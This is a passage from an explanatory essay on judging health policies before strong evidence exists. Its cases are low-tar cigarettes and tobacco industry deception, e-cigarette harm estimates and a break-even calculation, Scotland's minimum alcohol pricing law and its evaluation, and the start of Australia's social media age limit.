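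Alberta moved to close more sites without waiting for a stronger study. The Tyee's *Two More Alberta Safe Consumption Sites Close* (2026) reported in February, before the Red Deer paper appeared, that the sites in Calgary and Lethbridge would close. In March, Unpublished's *Alberta closing more supervised drug injection sites after study backs recovery approach* (2026) presented the closures as following the study, and said they would leave the province with three sites, where it once had seven. With the Lethbridge site gone, researchers can no longer extend the Red Deer study using Lethbridge as a comparison city where the service stayed open.

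## Low-tar cigarettes and e-cigarettes: estimating harm decades ahead

An overdose kills within minutes, so researchers could start counting deaths around Insite as soon as it opened. Smoking usually takes decades to cause lung cancer, so to judge a supposedly safer cigarette sooner, health authorities needed a stand-in outcome they could measure immediately. They chose the amount of tar a machine collected from each cigarette, and this measure misled them for more than thirty years.

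Studies in the 1950s had linked smoking to lung cancer, and researchers had produced cancers in mice by painting tobacco tar on their backs. Many smokers quit, but most could not or would not, and health officials reasonably expected that less tar would mean less cancer for those who kept smoking. *Cigarettes Butts and the Case for an Environmental Policy* recounts that the US Public Health Service concluded in 1966 that lower tar and nicotine would make smoke less harmful. Australian health authorities began publishing machine-measured tar levels in 1967, and the figures stayed on cigarette packets until 2006, according to *The Effects of Filter Ventilation and Expanded Tobacco*.

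### The machine and the smoker

The American test used a machine that took one two-second puff of 35 millilitres every minute. Tobacco industry researchers had picked those settings arbitrarily in the 1930s. By this measure, the average American cigarette's tar yield fell from 21.6 mg in 1968 to 12.0 mg in 1997, a drop of 44%.

The National Cancer Institute's *Risks Associated with Smoking Cigarettes with Low Machine-Measured Yields of Tar* (2001) explains why smokers got little benefit from low-tar cigarettes. People smoke largely for the nicotine, and when a cigarette gives them less of it per puff, they take larger or more frequent puffs, inhale more deeply or light more cigarettes until they get their usual dose. This is called compensation. Across 32 studies, smokers puffed every 34 seconds on average, far more often than the testing machine.

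Tar and nicotine come in the same smoke, so a smoker who returns to her old nicotine intake also takes in most of the tar she did before. According to official figures, the average cigarette yielded 16.0 mg of tar per milligram of nicotine in 1968 and 13.5 mg in 1997. As a rough estimate, a smoker who took in as much nicotine as before would therefore have cut her tar intake by about 16%, not 44%.

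Manufacturers' main innovation was to cut rings of tiny holes in the filter, which dilute the smoke with air. This made compensation easy, because the holes stayed open in the machine but a smoker's lips or fingers could cover them. In the most ventilated of 32 American brands, 83% of a standard puff was air, which left about 6 ml of smoke. With every hole blocked, the same puff could contain almost six times as much smoke.

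Tests on smokers' bodies gave very different results from the machine. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a Japanese study, measured cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, in smokers' urine. Going by the packets, people who smoked the weakest brands should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as people who smoked the strongest, but their cotinine levels were more than half as high. The mistake was to assume that people would smoke a new cigarette in the same way as the old one. The tar ratings were accurate for the machine, and health authorities were right that tar causes cancer.

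### Did low-tar cigarettes reduce lung cancer?

In the late 1960s and 1970s, researchers found less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar cigarettes than among other smokers. Yet lung cancer deaths kept rising as those cigarettes came to dominate the market. The American Cancer Society ran two large cohort studies more than 20 years apart. Tar yields fell sharply between them, but smokers' risk of lung cancer rose, even after adjustment for cigarettes per day and years of smoking.

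The National Cancer Institute review suggested two ways in which the favourable studies could have gone wrong. People who chose low-tar brands were often worried about their health, so more of them may have quit or cut down later. In a study that recorded smoking only once, the benefit would have appeared to come from the cigarette. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes smoked could also mislead, because some people smoked more after they switched. A man who went from 20 regular cigarettes a day to 25 light ones would be compared with people who smoked 25 regular ones, so he would seem to have reduced his risk even if it had not changed.

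The review found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. This does not prove that there was no benefit, and the review noted that death rates among younger British people might indicate a different outcome for them. But many smokers had switched to light cigarettes instead of quitting, and quitting would certainly have reduced their risk.

### What the tobacco companies knew

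The companies had better evidence than the health authorities. A 1961 Philip Morris memo discussed smokers' efforts to keep up their nicotine intake. In 1975, tests on real smokers showed that Marlboro Lights delivered as much tar and nicotine as regular Marlboros. The public learned of this research only after lawsuits forced the industry to release millions of pages of internal documents.

In public, the companies encouraged doubt. From 1954, American manufacturers jointly funded a research committee that kept describing the cause of lung cancer as an open question. Fisher, who had proposed that an inherited trait might explain the link with smoking, was a paid consultant to British manufacturers. In 1969, a Brown & Williamson executive wrote, "Doubt is our product." This strategy was easy to pursue, because when nobody can settle a question with a trial, the evidence always has gaps to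 point to.

Denial also stopped the companies from selling cigarettes that might really have been safer. They had worked on filters that removed particular toxins and on palladium treatments that reduced carcinogens in smoke. To advertise the results, they would have had to admit that their existing cigarettes were dangerous. Instead, they marketed "light" brands to smokers who were thinking of quitting.

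Independent researchers had discovered compensation long before 2001. *Cellular effects of smoke from "safer" cigarettes*, published in 1984, cited four recent studies as clear evidence that smokers compensated almost completely for lower nicotine. But because officials had endorsed low tar, critics seemed to need proof that the cigarettes had no benefit, which made it harder to change course. The National Cancer Institute review rejected that standard and put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed a product reduced harm. In 2006 a US federal judge ruled that the companies had deceived the public about light cigarettes.

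### What trials can show about e-cigarettes

E-cigarettes heat a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour without burning tobacco. Regulators want to know whether e-cigarettes help smokers quit, whether decades of vaping cause lung disease, and whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke. Researchers can use randomised trials to answer only the first question. They could not ethically assign non-smoking teenagers to vape, and in a trial lasting thirty years most people would not keep using the product they were assigned.

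There is good evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help people quit smoking. In *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, Lindson, Livingstone-Banks and colleagues (2025) combined nine trials with 2,703 participants that compared nicotine e-cigarettes with nicotine replacement such as patches and gum. They estimated, with high certainty on the GRADE scale, that about 9 in 100 people given e-cigarettes would be off cigarettes after at least six months, compared with 6 in 100 given nicotine replacement. About two more people per 100 quit with nicotine e-cigarettes than with nicotine-free ones, so the benefit probably does not come only from having something to hold and puff.

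*Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 reviews and found that all 21 pooled comparisons favoured nicotine e-cigarettes. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews draw on many of the same trials, including one from 2013 that appears in 12 of them.

The trials provide little evidence about long-term safety. Serious adverse events were 1.22 times as common with e-cigarettes as with nicotine replacement, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.73 to 2.03, and the trials followed people for a year at most. They could have detected a common harm that appears quickly, but not lung disease that takes twenty years to develop.

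### Does vaping lead teenagers to smoke?

Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later. Begh, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic cigarettes and subsequent cigarette smoking in young people*, reviewed 126 studies and found this association consistently in 28 large ones that followed individuals. Vaping may be a "gateway" that causes the later smoking. The association could also arise because teenagers who like taking risks, or whose friends smoke, are more likely to try both.

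One American study in the review, by Sun and colleagues, shows how much confounding can matter. After adjusting only for social background, the researchers found that young people who had vaped by the first of two surveys, held between 2017 and 2019, had 4.07 times the odds of having tried smoking by the second. When they also adjusted for exposure to other tobacco users, openness to smoking and risky behaviour, the odds ratio fell to 1.35 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 2.16). The E-value for 1.35 is about 2, so a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the remaining association.

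That adjustment may have gone too far, though. The survey measured openness to smoking after some of the teenagers had vaped. If vaping had made them more open to smoking, adjusting for openness would remove part of vaping's effect. In a British study that had followed children since infancy, adjustment hardly changed the result. Teenagers who had vaped by 14 had 5.31 times the odds of smoking by 17 in the unadjusted analysis and 5.25 times in the adjusted one.

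Studies of whole populations mostly suggest the opposite. Of 21 that Begh and colleagues could classify, 15 found that youth smoking fell as e-cigarettes became more available, or rose when governments restricted them, although three of the 15 results were not statistically significant. Some studies used US state laws as natural experiments. One found that each extra dollar of e-cigarette tax raised youth smoking by 1.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), and another found that bans on sales to minors raised it by 0.9 points. These comparisons avoid the problem that risk-taking teenagers choose to vape, but states that tax vaping may differ from other states in ways that also affect smoking.

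Both sets of findings could be correct, because vaping might lead some teenagers to smoke while keeping a larger number away from cigarettes. Begh and colleagues rated the evidence on both as very low certainty. The population studies make a large overall rise in smoking unlikely, but they cannot rule out a small one.

### Where "95% less harmful" came from

In August 2015 Public Health England, then a government health agency, announced that e-cigarettes were around 95% less harmful than tobacco. It based the number on a two-day workshop in London two years earlier. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes the workshop, which used multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a method for combining judgements about very different kinds of harm.

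Twelve specialists in fields such as pharmacology, toxicology, medicine and law compared 12 nicotine products on 14 criteria. Seven criteria covered harm to users, such as death, illness and dependence, and the other seven covered harm to everyone else, including injury from second-hand smoke and economic cost. The panel gave the most harmful product on each criterion a score of 100 and scored the rest in proportion, with zero meaning no harm.

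The panel then weighted each criterion by how large the gap was between the best and worst products and how much that gap mattered. A product's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the criterion's weight. With two criteria weighted 70% and 30%, a product scoring 5 and 10 would get 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 10, or 6.5. Cigarettes scored 99.6, small cigars 67, pipes 22, e-cigarettes 4, and nicotine patches and similar medicines about 2.

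The panel's scores for harm to others took account of how many people used each product worldwide, so e-cigarettes scored low partly because few people used them in 2013. Public Health England therefore used the panel's results for harm to users, which gave the 95% figure. But that figure combines death and illness with dependence, lost income and damaged relationships, so it does not mean that a vaper has 5% of a smoker's risk of dying.

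The *Lancet* attacked the claim in an editorial, *E-cigarettes* (2015). According to the panel's reply, the editorial objected that the evidence was thin, that the scores were opinions, and that the choice of panel and its members' financial interests could have caused bias. Nutt and colleagues had acknowledged a "lack of hard evidence" on most products and said they had no formal criterion for choosing experts. One panel member had consulted for an e-cigarette distributor. The editors of the journal that published the panel's paper noted that another had connections with an e-cigarette company linked to British American Tobacco.

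In *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking*, Nutt, Phillips and colleagues (2016) replied that no one person could control the result because members had to defend their scores to one another. They had also varied the scores and weights and found that the results held up. This is a fair answer to the charge that one biased member could have swayed the outcome, but it does not rule out that all twelve shared the same mistaken assumption.

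The panel also argued that years of sales with little evidence of serious harm were evidence of safety. This argument is reasonable for poisoning or sudden lung injury but weak for cancer, because even an ordinary cigarette launched in 2006 would have caused few lung cancers by 2016.

In 2020, Thomas Eissenberg and other researchers argued that the estimate was out of date. They called it a "factoid" and cited new devices and liquids and growing evidence of possible harm, as VCU News reported in *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*.

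Nobody has found a good replacement. One team tried to calculate vaping's relative harm from biomarkers, chemicals in the body that show what a person has been exposed to, but withdrew the estimate a year later. Wilson, Summers and colleagues (2022) explained in *Correction* that their seven biomarkers covered only a small share of the toxicants in vapour and left out fine particles and formaldehyde. Two of their five source studies had industry funding, and one of the others had only ten participants whose tests confirmed they were not smoking. Biomarkers are a better stand-in than machine-measured tar because they come from people using the product, but these seven covered too little to support an estimate.

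### How many new vapers cancel out one smoker who switches?

A government can still ask how wrong the 95% figure would have to be to change its policy. Set the lifetime harm of smoking at 1 and the harm of vaping at r. A smoker who switches completely avoids 1 − r. A person who takes up vaping, and who would otherwise have used no nicotine, adds r. The number of new users who cancel out one switch is therefore

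N = (1 − r) / r.

Now suppose that a share g of new users go on to smoke because they vaped. Each of them adds 1 instead of r, so the average new user adds g + (1 − g)r, and

N = (1 − r) / [g + (1 − g)r].

| Vaping's harm as a share of smoking's (r) | No gateway effect | 5% go on to smoke | 10% go on to smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| 15% | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 4 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
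| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The 15% row is included because the FDA relied on that figure when it proposed to ban menthol cigarettes, without citing specific evidence for it, according to UCSF's *FDA should extend scope of proposed standard prohibiting characterizing flavors in cigars*. Raising r from 5% to 15% cuts the break-even number from 19 to fewer than 6. A gateway effect matters most if vaping is fairly safe. If one new user in 20 goes on to smoke, the break-even number halves at r = 5% but hardly changes at r = 50%.

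If vaping also diverts teenagers who would otherwise have smoked, the sum changes again. Let d be the share of new users who are diverted. Each of them avoids a harm of 1, so the average new user adds a harm of g + (1 − g)r − d. With r and g both at 5%, the added harm falls to zero when d is just under 10%. Above that share, more young vapers would mean less total harm, which is why the disagreement between the individual and population studies matters so much.

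The formula also assumes that the smoker would otherwise have kept smoking. For a low-tar cigarette with no real benefit, r is 1 and N is zero, so even one smoker who switched instead of quitting made the overall result worse. Choosing between e-cigarettes and patches raises a milder version of this problem. Suppose that 9 in 100 smokers who try e-cigarettes quit smoking but vape for life, while 6 in 100 who try patches quit and then stop using nicotine. The total harm is 91 + 9r with e-cigarettes and 94 with patches, so e-cigarettes do better only if r is below one-third. *Nicotine or tobacco abstinence?* (Murray, Evison and Callister, 2022) plots net harm against r for the same choice.

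*Estimating the Population Health Impact of Recently Introduced Modified Risk Tobacco Products* describes one published model that predicted a much worse outcome. The model estimated that e-cigarette use in 2014 would lead 2,070 more American adults to quit smoking for at least seven years and 168,000 more young people to become smokers, resulting in a loss of 1.51 million years of life. This assumed that vaping was 95% less harmful than smoking. Assuming 50% instead raised the loss only to 1.60 million years, because nearly all of it came from the new smokers.

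The estimated number of quitters looks too low. The model covered 3.49 million smokers who had tried to quit and were using e-cigarettes. If e-cigarettes helped an extra 3 in 100 of them, as in the trials, about 105,000 more would have stopped smoking at six months. Many would relapse within seven years, but a relapse rate of 98% is hard to believe. The estimate of 168,000 new smokers is also doubtful, since nobody knows how much of the link between vaping and later smoking is causal.

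The calculations also leave out age. A smoker who switches at 55 has already suffered some of the damage, so switching cannot avoid the full 1 − r. A 15-year-old who starts vaping may continue for sixty years. People who both vape and smoke may gain very little.

### Britain, the United States and Australia

Wu and colleagues name three British health bodies that endorse e-cigarettes for quitting smoking: the Royal College of Physicians, the government's Office for Health Improvement and Disparities, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes clinical guidelines. In 2023 the government announced a plan to offer free vaping kits to a million smokers in England.

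When critics attacked the 95% figure in 2015, the Royal College of Physicians' *Joint statement from public health bodies* answered that regular vaping among young people was almost entirely confined to those who already smoked. Colourful disposable vapes later became popular with teenagers who had never smoked, and the UK banned single-use vapes in June 2025. The government also announced a tax on vaping liquid from October 2026 and sought powers to restrict flavours, packaging and shop displays. These measures are meant to keep vapes attractive to smokers but not to teenagers, though the same flavours may appeal to both.

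In the United States, a company must persuade the FDA that selling a new tobacco product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The law requires the agency to consider the whole population, including the chance that existing users will stop and non-users will start. This test is close to the break-even sum, and it puts the burden of proof on the company, as the National Cancer Institute had wanted. The FDA has rejected applications for huge numbers of flavoured products, and by July 2025 it had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products. Many shops sell unauthorised ones anyway, so Americans often use products that have not passed the test.

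Australia restricts access most tightly. Since July 2024, only pharmacies have been able to sell vapes legally. Since October 2024, federal rules have let adults buy them without a prescription after talking to a pharmacist, within limits on nicotine strength and flavour. Under-18s need a prescription, and some states have kept stricter rules for adults. These restrictions make sense if the main danger is that vapes attract new users, but they also make vapes harder to buy than cigarettes, which any adult can get at a supermarket.

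Many Australian pharmacies have chosen not to stock vapes, and a large illegal market has developed. The trials tested regulated products, and Lindson and colleagues warn that illegal ones may cause different harms. A strict law could therefore reduce the number of people who vape while raising r for those who continue.

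## Minimum alcohol pricing in Scotland: a law with an expiry date

It may take decades to learn whether regulators were right about vaping. Researchers can test alcohol laws much sooner, because deaths from drinking can fall soon after heavy drinkers cut back. The Scottish Parliament took advantage of this when it passed a minimum pricing law for alcohol that would lapse after six years unless parliament voted to keep it.

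The law took effect on 1 May 2018 and made it illegal to sell alcohol for less than 50p per unit (10 ml of pure alcohol). A three-litre bottle of 7.5% cider, which contains 22.5 units, had to cost at least £11.25, and a 70 cl bottle of 40% whisky, which contains 28 units, at least £14. Pubs and restaurants already charged more than this for most drinks, so the law mainly affected supermarkets and other shops. In *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol*, Beeston, Robinson and colleagues (2020) put the share of alcohol sold in shops that was affected at 47%.

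The minimum price applied to every licensed seller in Scotland from the same day, so nobody could randomise it. Ministers might have introduced it in a few randomly chosen towns instead, but drinkers could have shopped in the next town, and there would have been too few deaths to detect an effect. Alcohol directly causes about two deaths a month for every 100,000 people in Scotland, or about 12 a year in a town of 50,000. Even a large effect would have changed that yearly number by one or two.

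### From prices to deaths in the Sheffield model

Without a trial of the policy, the Scottish Government relied on forecasts from a computer model built at the University of Sheffield. *Model-based appraisal of the comparative impact of Minimum Unit Pricing* (Angus, Holmes and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that mattered most in court.

The model starts with data on how much people drink and what they pay. It divides them into moderate, hazardous and harmful drinkers, with harmful meaning more than 50 units a week for men or 35 for women. It then raises the price of every purchase below 50p per unit to exactly 50p and calculates how much less each group would buy. This calculation uses price elasticities, which give the percentage change in purchases for each 1% change in price. With an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price rise cuts purchases by 5%. Finally, the model converts the change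 in drinking into changes in hospital admissions and deaths, using published research on how drinking affects the risk of diseases and injuries. Some of these effects take up to 20 years to appear in full.

Angus and colleagues forecast that a 50p minimum would reduce drinking by 3.5% overall, by 7.0% among harmful drinkers and by 1.2% among moderate ones. There would be 2,036 fewer deaths in the first 20 years, and 121 fewer each year after that. They also reran the model with different assumptions:

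| Assumption changed | Fewer deaths a year at full effect |
|---|---|
| None | 121 |
| People drink more than they tell surveys | 215 |
| Elasticities estimated by the UK tax authority | 196 |
| Light drinking does not protect against any disease | 117 |

The law saves lives in all four model runs, but the runs share the same basic structure. No Scottish dataset recorded both what people paid and how much they drank, so the modellers had to combine separate surveys. They also lacked the data to account for people switching to cheaper drinks when prices rise.

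The model's weakest assumption was probably about how the heaviest drinkers would respond. In the model, harmful drinkers living in poverty would pay about 14% more per unit on average and drink 15% less, an elasticity of about −1.1. Beeston and colleagues cite evidence that the typical elasticity for alcohol is nearer −0.5, and that heavy drinkers respond proportionally less than others. At −0.5, this group would drink only about 7% less.

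The predicted fall in drinking had shrunk before the law took effect. In January 2012, an earlier version of the model had predicted a 5.7% fall at the same price. *Model-based appraisal of alcohol minimum pricing and off-licensed trade discount bans* (Meng, Hill-McManus and colleagues, 2012) describes that version.

### Six years unless parliament votes again

Parliament passed the law in May 2012, after an earlier attempt had failed. The Conservatives proposed the sunset clause, which made the law temporary. The governing Scottish National Party accepted it in return for Conservative votes, according to ShelfLife's *‘Sunset clause’ for Scottish Minimum Pricing Bill* (2012), a trade-press report. Jackson Carlaw, a Conservative member, said "we can drop it" if the policy did not work.

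The Scottish Parliament's *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012* required ministers to report after five years on the law's effects on health, crime, public safety, children, and the businesses of alcohol producers and sellers. They had to consult the industry as well as health and police bodies. Ministers could then ask parliament to renew the law, but only during the sixth year, and it would lapse if they did nothing.

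The six years began when the minimum price came into force, rather than when parliament passed the Act. This mattered because a fixed expiry date in 2018 would have ended the experiment just as it started. But like the Canadian exemption for Insite, the Act did not define success, for example by setting a number of lives the policy had to save.

### The Scotch Whisky case

The Scotch Whisky Association and two European trade bodies for spirits and wine challenged the Act in court. Ministers promised not to bring the Act into force until the case ended. It ended in November 2017 with the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017).

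EU law still applied in Scotland, and it treated a minimum price as a restriction on imports because cheap foreign wine and beer would lose their price advantage. A government could justify such a restriction on health grounds, but not if a measure less harmful to trade would work as well. The trade bodies accepted that a 50p minimum was an appropriate way to reduce harmful drinking, but argued that higher alcohol taxes would achieve the same thing.

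The judges therefore did not have to decide whether the Sheffield forecast was accurate. They used the model to compare a minimum price with higher alcohol taxes. Angus and colleagues had calculated that taxes would have to rise by 28% to prevent as many deaths among hazardous and harmful drinkers as the minimum price. The tax rise would make each moderate drinker spend an extra £17 a year, compared with £2 under the minimum price. Among harmful drinkers in poverty, it would prevent 46 deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with 119 under the minimum price. The court concluded that a tax would burden people whose drinking was not the problem and do less for those at greatest risk.

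The Scottish Government commissioned this modelling in 2015, three years after the Act passed. The court accepted it because it had to decide whether the evidence available when it ruled justified the law, not how parliament had reasoned in 2012. This rule is sensible when evidence is improving, though it could also reward a government that legislates first and looks for support afterwards. The Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *Modelling the impact of minimum unit pricing for alcohol in Scotland* records that the government had at least used earlier versions of the model when it proposed the legislation.

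The trade bodies also complained that nobody had analysed how the law would affect producers elsewhere in the EU. But their own economists had written that its consequences were "impossible to pin down with anything approximating total precision". The court thought it unrealistic to expect the government to "predict the unpredictable". The expiry date had already helped the policy through parliament, and the court treated it and the review as a significant reason to uphold the law, because parliament would have to justify continuing it in the light of experience.

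### Nineteen studies and a comparison with England

Public Health Scotland, the national public health agency, led the evaluation. The Scottish Government's mandatory report, *Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012*, which has the same title as the law, lists 12 studies that the agency ran or commissioned with government money and seven with other funding. Advisory groups that included the alcohol industry commented on drafts, but the researchers decided the conclusions.

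Like the American panel on needle exchange, the evaluators set out what should happen if the policy worked. Shops should obey the law, cheap alcohol should become more expensive, people should buy less of it, and harm should then fall. The first three happened. Sales below 50p per unit almost disappeared, and total alcohol sales fell by an estimated 3%. Cider and spirits, whose prices had risen most, accounted for much of the fall, and the households that had bought the most alcohol cut back the most. A general move towards healthier living would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

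Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, studied the last step. They used an interrupted time series to compare Scotland with England, which had no minimum price. They counted monthly deaths from 2012 to 2020 from conditions that only alcohol causes, such as alcoholic liver disease. Their model estimated how far Scottish deaths shifted after May 2018, adjusting for past trends, the time of year, pandemic restrictions and deaths in England.

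They estimated that the law reduced these deaths by 13.4% (95% confidence interval 8.3% to 18.4%), or 156 a year. If so, each year of litigation cost about 150 lives. The reductions were largest in the most deprived 40% of areas. Hospital admissions fell by an estimated 4.1%, but the interval ran from an 8.3% fall to a 0.3% rise. The researchers repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Comparison | Deaths | Hospital admissions |
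|---|---|---|
| England (main analysis) | −13.4% | −4.1% |
| England, leaving out the pandemic | −13.1% | −3.2% |
| North East England only | −13.8% | −2.8% |
| North West England only | −13.8% | +0.5% |
| Kidney, urinary and genital conditions instead of another place | −13.3% | +2.9% |
| England, with a false start date six months early | −2.1% | −0.2% |

The evidence that the law saved lives is much stronger than the evidence that it kept people out of hospital, because the estimate for deaths hardly changes with the comparison used, while the estimate for hospital admissions changes sign. The false start date is a useful check because a large "effect" before the law began would have pointed to some other cause. But the confidence intervals do not account for other changes that occurred in Scotland but not in England at about the same time. The evaluators looked for such changes and found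 little evidence that any explained the results.

The estimated effect is still surprisingly large. Sales fell by about as much as the Sheffield model had forecast, but the model predicted 121 fewer deaths a year only after 20 years, and that included deaths from conditions that alcohol only partly causes. Wyper and colleagues estimated 156 fewer deaths a year within 32 months, from a narrower set of conditions. One possible reason is that the risk of death rises steeply at high levels of drinking, so a modest cut by the heaviest drinkers can prevent many deaths. The Sheffield model also predicted a larger benefit when corrected for under-reported drinking. Even so, the main forecast would fit better with a true effect towards the lower end of Wyper and colleagues' interval, which starts at 69 fewer deaths a year.

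### Why recorded deaths went up

Recorded deaths rose during the same period. In 2022 alcohol directly caused 1,276 deaths in Scotland, 2% more than the year before, according to the Scottish Government's *Minimum Unit Pricing (MUP) Continuation and future pricing*. Critics could reasonably ask how deaths could rise under a policy that cut them by 13.4%.

The 13.4% reduction is relative to an estimate of the deaths that would have occurred without the law, not to deaths before it. If 156 fewer deaths a year is a 13.4% reduction, about 1,160 people a year would have died without a minimum price and about 1,010 died with it. If something else raises the expected number, actual deaths can also rise and still be lower than they would have been without the law.

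The pandemic pushed alcohol deaths up in both countries. Scotland's alcohol death rate rose by 15.6% in 2020 and 4.2% in 2021, leaving it about 20% above its 2019 level. England's rose by 19.3% and 6.9%, leaving it about 28% higher. Someone looking only at Scotland might conclude that the law had failed. The smaller Scottish rise is weak evidence by itself that the law worked, since the pandemic may have affected drinkers in the two countries differently, so the estimate that leaves out the pandemic is more convincing.

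### Dependent drinkers and other contrary findings

*Minimum unit pricing reduces alcohol-related harm to health* (Public Health Scotland, 2023) reported only limited evidence that people with alcohol dependence drank less. Some of those on low incomes spent money on alcohol before food. The law may have made them poorer without reducing their drinking.

This is difficult to reconcile with the results on deaths. Wyper and colleagues estimated that deaths from alcohol dependence fell by 23%, yet hospital admissions for it rose by 7%. Holmes, Morris and colleagues (2026) argue in *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* that deaths from dependence and liver disease could have fallen so quickly only if people who were already ill drank less. That is plausible, but they infer the change in drinking from the estimated change in deaths, so their argument is not separate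 evidence that the estimate is right.

Hospital admissions for short-term effects of drunkenness, such as alcohol poisoning, rose by an estimated 9.9%, although the range of uncertainty included a small fall. Wyper and colleagues suggest that some people ate less, or switched from cider to spirits, and so got drunk faster. These short-term effects cause only about 5% of the deaths in question, so they could not cancel out a large drop in deaths from liver disease.

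The evaluators found no consistent change in ambulance calls, emergency department visits, crime or illegal drug use. They also found no consistent effect on the alcohol industry as a whole, since higher prices generally made up for retailers' lost sales.

### An argument over the word "estimated"

Sandesh Gulhane, a Conservative member of the Scottish Parliament, raised concerns with the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, about how Public Health Scotland had presented its results. The authority's chair, Sir Robert Chote, replied that the final report's findings were "communicated clearly and impartially", according to the agency's *Update to Minimum Unit Pricing (MUP) for alcohol* (2023). He also commented on the need to communicate uncertainty consistently. The agency then reworded its short summary to make clear that the figures for sales, deaths and hospital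 admissions were estimates, and left the full report unchanged.

The correction was small but worth making, because many politicians were likely to read only the summary before they voted. It mattered most for hospital admissions, where the data were compatible with no effect.

The evaluators' independence was also open to question. The Scottish government paid for much of the work evaluating its own policy, and a director of Public Health Scotland publicly supported keeping the law on the day the final report came out. But Wyper and colleagues had published their analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to choose a favourable method. The agency's own staff had written many of the studies it rated, but it paid a team at University College London to check those ratings.

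### Renewal and the rise to 65p

The law was due to expire on 30 April 2024. *Reduction in sugar intake after the introduction of minimum unit pricing*, a study of the policy's effect on diet, reports that Parliament extended the law. The minimum price rose to 65p on 30 September 2024.

Most of the rise from 50p to 65p only made up for inflation. Holmes and colleagues calculate that the minimum price needed to reach 63p by the end of 2024 to be worth as much as 50p in 2018. Their new version of the Sheffield model predicts that the rise to 65p would reduce drinking by 12.0% and prevent 3,385 deaths over 20 years. But they simulated the change as if it had happened in 2019, to avoid using data from the pandemic, so the prediction is for a 30% rise after inflation.

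The price increase Scotland actually considered was smaller. In 2018 and 2019 prices, the existing 50p minimum was worth about 40p in 2024, and the proposed 65p minimum was worth about 52p. Interpolating between the model's results for nearby prices gives a fall in drinking of about 4% and roughly 1,600 fewer deaths over 20 years, just under half the published figure. This assumes that ministers keep raising the price with inflation, which the law does not require.

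The new forecast is also very sensitive to its assumptions. When Holmes and colleagues went back to the elasticities from their earlier work, the predicted reduction in deaths shrank by 63%. Correcting for under-reported drinking cut the predicted reduction by more than half, although a similar correction had increased the benefit in the 2016 model. Only measured results can show which version is closer to the truth, and the 2012 Act required just one report, on the first five years.

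Australia's Northern Territory introduced its own minimum price in 2018 and abolished it on 1 March 2025 after a change of government, despite evidence that the policy had reduced drinking and harm, according to *Evaluating the immediate impacts of the repeal of the Northern Territory minimum* (Miller, Man and colleagues, 2026). The Scottish results are a poor guide to what will happen there. According to *Population Drinking and Minimum Pricing Interventions*, a similar price covered 44% of the market in Scotland but only 18% in the Northern Territory, where it mainly affected cheap wine rather than spirits.

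## Australia's social media age limit: legislating first and measuring afterwards

Researchers could judge Scotland's minimum alcohol price by comparing Scotland with England, which had none. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect nationwide on 10 December 2025, so no part of the country can serve as a similar comparison. Although the law concerns social media rather than AI, it is a large, recent test of restricting a digital product first and measuring the effects afterwards. Governments might do the same with age limits for companion chatbots.

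The law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The national online safety regulator, eSafety, judged that the law covered Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Companies originally risked fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and a child can still watch YouTube without logging in.

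### What parliament knew in 2024

Studies had linked heavy social media use to anxiety, depression, poor sleep and substance use among teenagers. But the evidence was mostly correlational, and the links were often weak and depended on the child and the content they saw (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*). Causation can also run the other way, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

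The US Surgeon General's office had concluded that there was too little evidence to tell whether social media was safe enough for children. Supporters of precaution can take this as a reason to restrict social media until companies show that it is safe, roughly as the FDA does with new e-cigarettes. Opponents can reply that a lack of evidence of safety is not evidence of harm, and that social media also gives teenagers friendship, information and support. An Australian parliamentary committee called the problem "wicked" because both the benefits and the dangers were real.

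A mistaken age limit would therefore do more harm than a mistaken warning about aspirin, because parents had a ready substitute for aspirin. Just before the limit began, 44% of Australian children in eSafety's study expected it to affect them badly and 19% expected it to help. Some worried about losing touch with relatives overseas, and one used Snapchat to swap shifts at work. The evidence justified testing an age limit, but it was too weak to predict that the limit would improve teenagers' mental health.

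Researchers could ethically have asked volunteers to give up social media for a few weeks and chosen at random who went first. But that trial would have shown what happens to a teenager who leaves while her friends stay, whereas the law is meant to make them all leave together. The effect could be quite different if nobody is missing out.

### Four thousand families and a shrinking sample

The evaluation began before the law took effect. In November and December 2025, eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, along with one parent of each child, and plans to follow them for two years. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* names Stanford University's Social Media Lab as the lead academic partner and lists 11 outside experts as advisers. The team also publicly registered the study's design. These safeguards matter because eSafety also enforces the law it is evaluating.

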